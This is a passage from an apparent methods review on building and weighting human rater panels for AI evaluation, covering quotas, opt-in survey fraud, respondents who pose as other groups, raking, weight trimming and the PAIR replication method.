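For a rating panel, a lottery would remove the advantage of being first to click, but it wouldn't change who volunteered. An assembly's pool starts from random invitations and an opt-in panel doesn't, so even if every member of an opt-in panel has an equal chance of selection, the chances of everyone else remain unknown.

### A panel matched to America, mostly from elsewhere

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied LEXIMIN to AI raters in a method called DemPO. They started with the 1,394 PRISM participants, from all countries, who had rated model replies, and drew a panel to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each trait had its own quotas, which allowed a group's share to differ from its population share by up to a tenth, so a group with 20%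 of the population could have 18% to 22% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people, about 10% of the available raters.

The finished panel met every quota, and every share was within 4.4 percentage points of its target. But only 56 of the 145 raters came from PRISM's American study, while 27 came from the British one and 62 from elsewhere. Sana and colleagues describe this as a practical compromise to get enough raters. It is also an extreme example of what quotas don't control, because a married, employed Protestant woman with a degree counts toward the same quotas whether she lives in Ohio or Johannesburg. Meeting all seven quotas therefore doesn't ensure that the raters think as Americans of the same description do.

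The researchers then trained versions of Llama, Meta's open model, on different sets of ratings. They tested these models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write and vote on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions based on the principles. For the largest version, the model trained on the 145 raters' ratings beat the one trained on all of PRISM 62% of the time and the one trained on ratings from PRISM's 230 rebalanced American raters 58% of the time.

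Sana and colleagues also tried keeping all 1,394 raters and weighting each by their chance of selection in the lottery. This gives the same training objective as using a single panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The weighted version beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change how a trained model behaves, but not that a mostly foreign panel represented Americans better than Americans did. The researchers drew only one panel of 145, and another draw might have ranked differently. The two sets of raters also differed in size, nationality and the conversations they rated. And an AI model judged the answers against broad written principles, which isn't the same as asking American adults which answers they prefer. Comparing several panels of the same size, all from the United States, some drawn with quotas and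 some without, would make it easier to tell whether the quotas caused the improvement.

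## Recruiting from online panels: who joins and who is misidentified

When a quota is full, the panel has the right number of people who say they belong to a group. These people may still judge AI outputs differently from the rest of the group, and some may not belong to it at all. Researchers can look for both problems by comparing online volunteers' answers with official statistics on matters such as who receives food stamps. In a large American test, the volunteers' answers were about twice as far from the official figures as those of randomly recruited people. The errors were largest among volunteers who said they were under 30 or Hispanic.

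### Testing volunteers against official figures

In June and July 2021, the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 29,937 US adults, about 5,000 from each of three opt-in samples and three probability panels. The probability panels recruit by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) describes the results.

The opt-in samples had quotas for ethnicity, education, and age combined with gender, based on the American Community Survey. Pew Research Center then weighted all six samples the same way on 12 variables, including religion, internet use, and voter registration. Few rating panels match their raters on so many traits.

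The researchers compared each sample with 28 official benchmarks. For example, 9% of US adults have a food allergy, but the average figure in the opt-in samples was about 15%, an error of 6 percentage points. Across all the benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points in the opt-in samples and 2.6 in the probability panels. The figures for separate groups use the 25 benchmarks that the official sources break down by group:

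| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Aged 65 and over | 2.6 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |
| Hispanic | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Black | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |
| White | 5.8 points | 1.7 to 2.6 points |

Errors that vary this much between groups distort a panel's comparisons between them. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps by 16 points overall and by 25 points among Hispanic adults. Since about 17% of US adults are Hispanic, the error for everyone else must have been about 14 points. A researcher comparing Hispanic adults with others would have overstated the difference by roughly 11 points, even if the panel had the right number of people in each group.

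This evidence about rating panels is indirect, because no official statistics exist on what Americans think of a chatbot's replies. Panels could measure opinions more or less accurately than they measure facts about benefits, but the main cause of the errors seems to have been something that would also distort ratings.

### People who answer yes to everything

The questionnaire asked about four government benefits: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. According to official data, only 0.1% of adults received three or four of them in the previous year. In the opt-in samples, 6% to 9% of respondents said they had, with rates of 15% to 18% among those under 30 and 16% to 19% among Hispanic respondents. It is hard to believe that opt-in panels attract such people at 60 to 90 times the normal rate, though they may well attract people on low incomes.

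A simpler explanation is that some people answer yes to almost any question. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents answered yes to at least 10 of the survey's 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% in the probability panels. Among opt-in respondents, the share was 15% for people under 30 and 19% for Hispanic people.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) gives an even clearer example from 2022, when Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share rounds to 0%, but 12% of those who said they were under 30 claimed to have one, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic.

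Pew Research Center thinks that people who give false answers for money probably also give a false age or ethnicity, not that young or Hispanic people lie more. These respondents may guess that a survey wants Hispanic participants, or that answering "no" will disqualify them. The survey's menu of birth years also started with the most recent, so claiming to be 22 took less scrolling than claiming to be 68, which might be why the over-65s seemed so accurate. These explanations are speculative because the study was not designed to measure motives.

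Weighting can't remove errors caused by false demographic answers because it relies on what people say about themselves. If someone falsely claims to be Hispanic and Hispanic people are underrepresented, weighting gives that person's answers more influence. Ordinary quality checks didn't help much either. According to Pew Research Center, the company that ran the opt-in surveys removed 259 people, less than 2% of the total, for answering too fast, giving repetitive answers or similar problems.

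False answers can make groups appear to differ when they don't. In December 2023, an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked its probability panel the same question a month later, and 3% of people under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

### What impostors do to a comparison

Suppose the company's panel has 200 places for group P, and impostors fill 40 of them. The 160 genuine members object to the replies at P's true rate of 40%, which gives 64 objections. If the impostors object 60% of the time, they add 24. The total is then 88 objections from 200 raters, so P's measured rate rises from 40% to 44% and its difference from Q rises from 10 points to 14. The population average changes much less, from 32% to 32.8%, because P is only a fifth of the population.

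If impostors make up a share $f_P$ of the people who say they belong to P and $f_Q$ of those who say they belong to Q, and all impostors object at the rate b, the measured difference is

$$D' = \big[(1-f_P)\mu_P + f_P b\big] - \big[(1-f_Q)\mu_Q + f_Q b\big]$$

When both groups have the same share of impostors, b cancels out and the measured difference shrinks to (1 − f)D. With 20% in each group, the company would find 8 points instead of 10. Impostors concentrated in one group can raise or lower the measured difference. If the 40 false P raters objected only 20% of the time, it would be 6 points.

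How often impostors object depends on the task. In the conversation study by Aroyo and colleagues, a single yes marked a conversation as unsafe, so a rater who answered yes to every question would have marked every conversation unsafe. If raters choose the better of two replies, careless ones will choose more or less at random, which moves their group's result towards 50%.

A rate of false claims that looks harmless for the whole panel can badly distort the results for a small group. Suppose an opt-in panel has 10,000 members, of whom 400 belong to group P. If 1% of the other 9,600 falsely claim to belong, they add 96 people and make up 19% of everyone who says they are in P. If P had 2,000 genuine members instead, the same rate would add 80 people, or about 4% of the group.

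### A survey spoiled by fraud

Quotas can make fraud worse because the places for scarce groups stay open longest and anyone who claims to belong to those groups can fill them. A British survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, had this problem. The charity's 2025 report, *The Quiet Revival*, said monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 had risen from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, according to Religion News Service's *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026).

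Random samples showed no such revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) cites the British Social Attitudes survey, in which 8% of people aged 18 to 34 were churchgoing Christians in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026 after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent respondents in its 2024 survey data.

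YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* (2026) says that the survey used combined quotas for age and ethnicity to get the right ethnic mix among young people, because ethnicity and religion are closely related. But fewer genuine respondents are available in hard-to-reach groups, and fraudsters pretend to belong to those groups because they expect more surveys and more money. YouGov also failed to use some of its fraud checks properly. YouGov says that fraud changed the main result by a few points, but it can't calculate the full effect.

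This is awkward for anyone building a rating panel, because combined quotas are also the best way to get the right mix of ages within each group. They are still worth using, but it is a reason for suspicion if a cell that was almost impossible to fill suddenly fills up.

### Answers written by AI

Some false respondents may be language models. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood warned in *PNAS* that these models can complete online surveys and escape the usual checks, which he called a potential existential threat to online survey research. He was describing what AI can do, and researchers disagree about how often it happens.

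Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) collected 5,200 responses in 13 samples from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They flagged 11% to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk as automated, but no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, so they looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models.

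Prolific paid for the study, employs two of its authors and created the tool that detected AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a test, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. The test used only five AI systems, one of them Prolific's own, and fraudsters may use others. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, objects that outsiders can't verify its results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Natalia Pinzón, who researches fraud in online surveys and had no part in the study, called the study rigorous.

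Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed their own tests for AI respondents. Among people they tested in person, 2.4% failed, so some of the online failures were probably false alarms. The 6% was for Prolific, according to *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a conference talk by a pollster who is critical of opt-in panels. If the tests caught every AI and wrongly flagged 2.4% of humans, about 4% of the Prolific participants were AI.

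The studies may partly disagree because they count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person who uses a chatbot to help with some answers, an AI that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an AI that keeps up its own account on a platform. The last is much harder because platforms track their members' devices and behaviour over time. One of the paper's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

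Online participants commonly use chatbots to help them answer questions. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by a research organisation that runs its own probability panel, cites a study in which 34% of online participants said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. This is less of a problem for rating panels that only ask people to click on a score than for those that ask for written reasons. But if a rater pastes the replies into a chatbot and copies its rating, the panel records the chatbot's judgement instead of the rater's.

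These estimates will soon be out of date. Andrew Gordon, lead author on the Prolific-funded study, told Retraction Watch that predicting even a couple of months ahead had become difficult.

### What checks can catch

Careless and dishonest humans are still a larger problem than AI, according to Gordon and colleagues. They found that platforms that recruit and manage their own members provided better data than those that also buy participants from elsewhere, and marketplaces, which resell access to many panels, did worst. The difference between platform types was several times larger than the effect of AI. The platforms that managed their own members were also the cheapest per good response.

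The source of the participants isn't always clear. When Langer asked panel companies how they recruit, one replied that people join "by invitation", which on further questioning meant a banner advertisement on social media. Langer also describes how US prosecutors charged eight people over a $10 million scheme to sell fabricated survey data, in which senior staff at a survey company allegedly paid people to pose as genuine participants.

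Researchers usually guard against poor-quality answers with attention checks, such as a question with an instruction to pick a particular answer. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) tested opt-in sources with 13,053 participants in total. Samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, even in their attitudes, but their members were often less attentive or honest. Two attention checks early in the survey improved answer quality without making the sample less representative.

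Pew Research Center, by contrast, says that past studies found such questions unsuccessful at identifying bogus respondents. Both findings could be right, since attention checks catch people who aren't reading but not careful readers who lie about being Hispanic. NORC adds that strict screening can remove genuine respondents who have poor internet connections or limited digital skills. If such people are more common in one group, the screening will distort that group's results.

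Researchers who compare groups therefore need to check who raters are as well as whether they are paying attention. They can hide which groups they are looking for, ask for age and ethnicity again during the task, and compare the answers with what each rater told the platform on joining. They can also include an answer that no honest person would choose. Langer gives the example of a survey that asks skydivers for their favourite brand of parachute and lists one that doesn't exist.

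Official documents can help too. In *AI agent debate*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, says the platform verifies identity to the standard of a bank. This should make it much harder to invent an age or run several accounts, but identity documents usually don't record ethnicity, education or religion.

### Genuine volunteers who think differently

Even if every rater is honest, volunteers may not think like the rest of their demographic group. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans' attitudes to AI provides some evidence. In November and December 2024, its researchers put the same questions to a Prolific "representative" sample of 1,510 people and to 1,099 people whom the polling company Ipsos had recruited from several online panels.

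The Prolific and Ipsos samples were both close to the census on age and sex. After the researchers weighted both to census figures, the samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. Prolific respondents also had less moral concern for AI and saw it as less of a threat. With samples this large, a gap of about 4 percentage points is statistically significant, so some of the differences may be too small to matter.

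The Prolific sample was more liberal and less religious than the Ipsos sample, and more of its members had talked with an AI or robot (64% versus 29%). To test whether such traits explained the gap in attitudes, the researchers estimated how much of the gap would disappear if both samples had the same mix of measured traits, and treated the rest as unexplained.

Age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only 4% of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples in moral concern for AI, and 8% of the gap in support for caution about developing sentient AI. On the other four measures, the Prolific sample scored lower than the Ipsos sample even though its members' traits predicted higher scores, so adjusting for those traits would have made the gaps larger.

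The Ipsos sample also came from opt-in panels with quotas, so the comparison shows that two panels with similar demographics can disagree, but not which one is closer to the public. In the Ipsos sample, 17% believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11% on Prolific. People who say yes to everything may account for some of this difference, but their presence doesn't easily explain why the Ipsos sample reported so much less experience with AI.

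Prolific did better in a comparison with a random sample. Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, asked a representative Prolific sample of 800 people questions about online privacy and security from a 2019 national Pew survey of 4,272 randomly recruited adults. The Prolific answers were generally close to the Pew answers on experiences, perceptions and beliefs. They were very different on technical knowledge and social media use, although habits may also have changed between the surveys.

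Rating a chatbot's reply is probably more like giving an opinion than answering a technical question, which is encouraging. The difference in social media use is more worrying, because social media use helped predict people's labels in the hate speech research that Fleisig and colleagues cite.

### Whether random samples are still better

Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that probability panels no longer deserve their reputation. They note that only about 2% or 3% of the people invited to the most rigorous American surveys now take part, and they doubt that these few resemble the rest. In one analysis, all 81 probability-based polls from the two months before the 2020 presidential election overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote, and their average error was larger than the nonprobability polls'. In 2024, probability polls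 were slightly more accurate than nonprobability polls overall, but slightly less accurate among pollsters who were open about their methods.

Enns and Marshall also criticise the 2021 comparison because two of its three opt-in samples used marketplaces and all three relied on simple quotas instead of more sophisticated ways of selecting volunteers. Enns, Goranson and colleagues put the same questions to a panel run by the survey company Verasight and found it more accurate than any of the three samples. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of sample.

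The criticism of low response rates is fair, but low response doesn't seem to have ruined the accuracy of the probability panels in the 2021 study. Pew Research Center reports that 1.4%, 3% and 7% of the people originally invited to the three panels took part, counting those who never joined or later dropped out as nonrespondents. The panel with the 1.4% rate had the smallest average error of all six samples, at 2.3 points.

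Elections may also be an unusually favourable test for opt-in samples. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) notes that all three probability panels overestimated 2020 voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, because politically active people are more willing to join. The opt-in samples were within 3 points of actual turnout, although they did much worse on most other subjects.

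Probability panels also produce errors. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combined 44 studies from 12 countries and found that their estimates differed from the benchmarks by an average of 23% of the benchmark's value. For a trait that 10% of people have, an error of that size would give an estimate of 7.7% or 12.3%. The errors were larger for sensitive topics. The analysis didn't calculate a matching figure for opt-in panels, so it can't show which type is more accurate.

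Dutwin (2025), in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, argues that opt-in samples often match national benchmarks but become unreliable for Hispanic, Black and young adults. Dutwin also has a commercial interest, as the head of NORC's probability panel. But the 2021 results support the argument, and accurate election forecasts don't refute it.

A company that can't afford a probability panel for all its ratings could use one to check its volunteers' result. It could show some of the same replies to 300 P members and 300 Q members of the panel, and compare the difference between P and Q there with the difference among its volunteers. If each person gave one verdict, the margin of error on the panel's difference would be about 7.6 points even before weighting. The check would therefore reveal a very large error in the volunteers' result but would probably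 miss the 4-point error that the impostors caused.

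## Weighting the ratings to population shares

A company that has already collected its ratings can still correct the mix of raters by giving some raters more weight than others. Weighting serves much the same purpose as a quota and depends on the same assumption about volunteers. It also makes the result less precise. In a large American test on opt-in samples, even the best weighting method removed only about 30% of the error.

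### One weight per cell

Post-stratification gives everyone in a cell the same weight, which is the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the panel:

$$w_c = \frac{N_c/N}{n_c/n}$$

Here $N_c$ of the N people in the population and $n_c$ of the n raters belong to cell c. The company's original panel had 100 P raters and 900 Q raters. P is 20% of the population and 10% of the panel, so each P rater gets a weight of 2. Each Q rater gets a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89. The 40 P raters who object now count as 80 people, and the 270 Q raters who object count as 240. That makes 320 in 1,000, so the average rises from 31% to the correct 32%.

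The company can calculate these weights without the ratings, so it can use one set for every reply the panel judges, but the calculation can't show which traits matter. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) recommends traits that predict either the answers or who takes part. In *balance* (2023), a guide to Meta's weighting software, Sarig, Galili and Eilat are stricter. They advise leaving out traits unrelated to the answers, because these make the weights more unequal without making the estimate more accurate. That advice is hard to follow when a panel judges many kinds of reply, since a trait may matter for only some of them.

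### What unequal weights cost

The statistician Leslie Kish devised the usual formula for the loss of precision. Suppose the ratings $y_i$ are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average is $\sum w_i y_i / \sum w_i$. Multiplying a rating by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the variance of the weighted average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum w_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}$$

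An equally weighted sample of m people would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The company's weights add up to 1,000 (100 × 2 plus 900 × 0.889), and their squares add up to 1,111 (100 × 4 plus 900 × 0.790). Dividing the square of the first sum, 1,000,000, by 1,111 gives 900, so the company's 1,000 raters give the precision of 900 equally weighted raters.

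The formula is approximate because it treats P's and Q's verdicts as equally variable. P's vary slightly more, because 40% is closer to an even split than 30%, and an exact calculation gives 887 instead of 900. The formula also assumes independent ratings, so a company that collects several ratings from each person should apply it to each rater's average.

Kish's formula also measures only the precision lost through weighting. Here the margin of error on the average grows by about 0.2 points, but the weights remove an error of a full point, so weighting is worthwhile. If P and Q had judged the replies alike, weighting would have increased the margin of error by the same amount without removing any error.

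### Raking, and where it fails

Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell and at least one rater in each, so researchers who use many traits soon have cells with no raters. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, tried to match an election poll of 2,062 Americans to the population on eight traits, including education, religion and region. The traits formed 12,347 cells, and the cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population.

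Raking avoids this problem because it needs only a separate total for each trait. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes it as the most common weighting method in public opinion surveys. The researcher adjusts the weights to match the total for one trait, then the next. Each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones, so the researcher repeats the cycle until every total matches.

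For an example, take a simpler country in which half of each group is under 40. In P, 30% of younger people and 50% of older people object to the replies, which still averages 40%. In Q the figures are 20% and 40%, which average 30%. The company's panel has far too few older P raters, and it rakes to two totals, 20% from P and 50% under 40:

| | Younger P | Older P | Younger Q | Older Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
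| Raters on the panel | 80 | 20 | 420 | 480 |
| After matching group | 160 | 40 | 373 | 427 |
| After matching age | 150 | 43 | 350 | 457 |
| After repeating until both match | 155 | 45 | 345 | 455 |
| Correct numbers for this population | 100 | 100 | 400 | 400 |

Matching the groups doubles every P rater's weight, which raises the share of younger people to 53%. Matching age brings that share back to 50% but leaves P's total at 193 instead of 200. Repeating both steps a few more times corrects both totals.

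After raking, the age mix within P is still badly wrong. About 78% of the weighted P raters are under 40, compared with half of P's population, so P's estimate is about 34.5% instead of 40%. Without weights, it was 34%. The weighted Q raters now include too many older people, and Q's estimate is 31.4%. The estimated difference between the groups is 3.1 points. The true difference is 10 points and the unweighted panel gave 3.3, so raking has made the comparison slightly worse. Yet the population average is exactly right, at 32%, because the two groups' errors cancel, as they did in the earlier panel.

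Raking fails here because each step multiplies the weights of a whole group, such as all P raters or all younger raters, by a single number. It can't raise the weight of older P raters without also raising that of younger P raters or older Q raters. In the population, the ratio of younger to older people is the same in P and Q. The panel has 4 younger P raters for each older one and 0.875 younger Q raters for each older one, so P's ratio is about 4.6 times Q's. Raking changes both ratios by the same factor, so P's remains about 4.6 times Q's however often the company repeats the cycle.

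Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raking to draw conclusions about a subgroup when a joint table is available. The problem can affect national results too. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, many polls before the 2016 US presidential election missed a shift among White voters without a degree, particularly in the Midwest. Matching race, education and region separately doesn't ensure the right number of White Midwestern voters without a degree.

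Weighting all four cells fixes the comparison. Younger and older raters get weights of 1.25 and 5 in P, and 0.95 and 0.83 in Q. P's figure returns to 40%, Q's to 30% and the difference to 10 points.

But the 20 older P raters now account for half the weight in P's figure. If one of them changes a verdict, the figure moves by 2.5 points, four times as much as if a younger P rater did. By Kish's formula, the 100 P raters now give only as much precision as 64 equally weighted raters, and the margin of error on P's figure rises from about 9 points to 12. Recruiting more older P raters would have been much better.

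As with quotas, the company can compromise by combining group and age into one trait with four categories, then raking on that trait and on education. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a more general version that matches the separate totals exactly and the combinations as closely as the data allow, giving priority to combinations of fewer traits.

### Trimming large weights

Weights can become much larger than 5. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking can produce extreme weights that make its results unreliable. A common remedy is trimming, which reduces the largest weights to a limit and spreads the excess over other raters.

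The company could limit the weights of its 20 older P raters and give the excess to the 80 younger ones, so that P keeps its 20% of the total weight. The last column of the table combines bias and random error by taking the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance.

| Largest weight | P's expected figure | Margin of error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no trimming) | 40% | ±12.1 points | 6.1 points |
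| 4 | 38% | ±10.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 36% | ±9.6 points | 6.3 points |
| 2 (all P raters equal) | 34% | ±9.2 points | 7.6 points |

Trimming to 4 is slightly better than not trimming, and trimming to 2 is clearly worse. The company couldn't make this table in practice, because it would need P's true figure. It should at least choose the limit before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the one that gives the answer it prefers.

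Some researchers set the limit by percentile instead. Mercer and colleagues trimmed weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles between stages of their more complex methods. This seems reasonable for estimates about a whole country, but on the company's panel it would undo the correction to P's figure. Only 2% of the raters have a weight of 5, so trimming at the 95th percentile would cut those weights to 1.25, the same as for younger P raters, and P's figure would return to 34%. A researcher who compares groups should therefore set the limit separately within each group.

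Limiting extreme weights can also make the margin of error misleading. Sarig and colleagues demonstrate their software on invented data about happiness, where the true average is 56.3 and an unrepresentative sample of 1,000 people averages 48.6. Their default method estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample and gives unlikely kinds more weight, but limits extreme adjustments. Weighting raises the average to 53.4, which removes about 62% of the error, and reduces the effective sample size to 527. The 95% interval, 52.2 to 54.6, falls well short of the true average because it accounts for random error but not for the remaining bias.

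### The assumption inside each cell

Like quotas, weights work only if the people in a cell who join the panel rate as the rest would, an assumption that survey statisticians call "missing at random within cells". If $W_c$ is a cell's population share, $\mu_c$ is the true average in the cell and $m_c$ is the average among the kind of people who join the panel, the error that remains after post-stratification is

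$$\sum_c W_c\,(m_c - \mu_c)$$

apart from random variation. The weights put the right $W_c$ in front of each bracket, but they can't change what is inside it.

Suppose that 50% of older P members object to the replies, but only 40% of those who join online panels do, perhaps because they are more at ease with chatbots. Weighting then raises P's figure from 32% to 35%, which is still too low but more accurate. If only 20% of the older joiners object, weighting lowers P's figure from 28% to 25%. The result gets worse because weighting gives more influence to the older joiners, who represent their cell worst.

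Using more traits can make the assumption more plausible. Older P members who join a panel may differ a lot from other older P members, but less from those with the same education and internet habits. But Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that using more traits also makes the estimate harder to calculate, because more cells have few raters or none.

Weighting also requires that every kind of person has some chance of taking part, which people who never go online do not have.

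### Which matters more, the method or the traits

Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested how much weighting helps real opt-in samples. In June and July 2016, three companies each surveyed more than 10,000 Americans, using the same demographic quotas. Mercer's team compared the answers with 24 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys, on topics such as voting, volunteering and income.

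They tried raking, propensity weighting and matching, alone and in combination. Propensity weighting uses a model to estimate how likely a person with given traits is to be in the opt-in sample, and gives less likely people more weight. Matching draws a random target sample from a model of the population, finds the most similar volunteer for each person in it and discards the rest.

The researchers applied each method twice, once with age, sex, ethnicity, education and region, and once with four political traits as well. These were party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian. The average errors were:

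| Weighting | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Demographic traits, average across methods | 7.6 points |
| Demographic and political traits, raking | 6.3 points |
| Demographic and political traits, best method | 6.0 points |

Adding the political traits reduced the error by 1.4 points on average, while the most elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. More interviews didn't help much either. With raking on all the traits, the average error was 6.3 points with either 2,000 or 8,000 respondents, so the half-point margin of error for 8,000 volunteers greatly understated how far off the estimates were.

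The choice of traits mattered most for questions closely related to them. Weighting on the full set of traits cut the average error on political engagement from 22.3 points to 10.6. Adding the political traits also changed the results for attitudes, lowering estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, from 51% to 46%.

Weighting increased the error on personal finances. The volunteers were better educated than the public but poorer. Giving less weight to graduates corrected the education figures but made the sample even poorer. The same could happen to a rating panel if, say, its members are too young but unusually cautious about AI for their age.

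Weighting did even less for some subgroups. Raking on all the traits left an average error of 10.5 points for Hispanic respondents, and the most complex combination of methods reduced it only to 9.8. Mercer and colleagues suspected that the Hispanic samples were unbalanced in ways the traits didn't capture. Part of the reason may be that some respondents falsely claimed to be Hispanic, a problem Pew later suspected in other opt-in samples.

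Later tests mostly gave similar results. Holliday, Reny and colleagues (2021), in *Democracy Fund + UCLA Nationscape Methodology and Representativeness Assessment*, repeated most of Pew's questions in July 2019 in Nationscape, a very large opt-in survey. They used simple raking with many more traits, including income, household language and 2016 vote, and matched several pairs of traits jointly, such as race with education. On the shared questions, Nationscape's average error was 6.0 points, compared with 5.6 for Pew's samples.

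Nationscape did better on food stamps, overestimating the share of recipients by 6 points instead of 13. Weighting on income may have helped, since Mercer and colleagues had thought a more direct measure of people's finances might reduce the error. But Nationscape also used a different supplier and an attention check, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of weighting on income.

Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, applied propensity weighting to the three opt-in samples from Pew's 2021 comparison, using a probability panel to represent the population. On 12 yes-or-no questions, the average errors were 9.1, 9.2 and 6.5 points, compared with 8.7, 8.4 and 6.1 using Pew's own weights. The difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because Sen and Lahiri weighted on only five traits and Pew on 12. Errors among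 people under 30 remained large with both sets of weights.

Sen and Lahiri then corrected the answers directly. They used two opt-in samples and two probability panels to estimate how far off volunteers of each age were on each question, and subtracted that error from the answers in the third opt-in sample. The sample's largest error fell from 22 points to 9. A company could try the same with ratings, but only if a probability panel had judged the same replies or very similar ones.

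Just as Pew weights on political traits, a rating panel might weight on how often people use chatbots and whether they think toxic content online is a problem, if a recent probability survey has asked the same questions.

### Copying ratings to train a model

Researchers who use human ratings as training data face the same imbalance. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to such data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, copies ratings from underrepresented groups until each group's share of the ratings matches its share of the population.

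PAIR starts with the usual weight, population share divided by panel share. It multiplies all the weights by a constant if necessary, rounds each to a whole number, and repeats each rating that many times. The constant can reduce rounding error. For example, the company's weights of 2 and 0.89 would round to 2 and 1, making P only 18% of the data. Multiplying both by 4.5 first gives 9 and 4, which makes P's share exactly 20%.

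Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation with 3,000 real tweets. People had already labelled whether each tweet was offensive and whether it was hate speech, and the researchers used 12 of these labels per tweet to calculate the share who said yes. They then invented two types of rater, each half of the population. Type A raters were less likely to say yes than that share implied, and type B raters more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points.

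The researchers generated four sets of labels:

| Dataset | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced set, type A makes up two-thirds of the labels and type B one-third, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5, or 1 and 2 after multiplying by 4/3. If type A finds a tweet offensive 30% of the time and type B 70%, the correct figure for the population is 50%. On average, the share of labels marking the tweet offensive would be 43% in the smaller unbalanced set, 40% in the larger one, and 50% in the adjusted set.

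The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set and checked its predictions on 500 other tweets. They mainly measured calibration, using the average gap between the model's probability of "offensive" and the share of the original raters who chose that label. For offensive language, the model trained on the adjusted labels was about as well calibrated as the one trained on representative labels. The models trained on unbalanced labels were less well calibrated, and their errors grew as the two types of rater differed more in their labels.

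The F1 score, which measures how well a model's yes-or-no verdicts identify offensive tweets, hardly differed between the datasets. That makes sense, because moving a prediction from 43% to 50% matters for calibration but changes the verdict only on tweets near the cutoff. PAIR may therefore be of little use to a company that needs only a verdict, and more useful to one that wants to know how many people would object.

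For hate speech, PAIR did not clearly improve calibration or F1 on the full data, where only about 17% of the labels were positive. Over part of the range, the model trained on representative labels was the worst calibrated of all. Among tweets that 40% to 60% of people had labeled as hate speech, the adjusted and representative models showed signs of outperforming the unbalanced ones, but this subset had only a few hundred tweets.

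Copying corrects the groups' shares without adding any information. Each tweet in the adjusted set has 12 labels, but the six from type B still come from only three raters. Kish's formula, with six weights of 1 and three weights of 2, gives an effective size of 144/18, or 8, which is smaller than the original nine labels. Software that treats the 12 labels as separate opinions will report a margin of error about 18% too small. If the three B raters happen to be unusually tolerant, PAIR repeats their tolerance. PAIR also cannot add type B labels to a tweet that has no B rater, which would often happen with a handful of raters per item.

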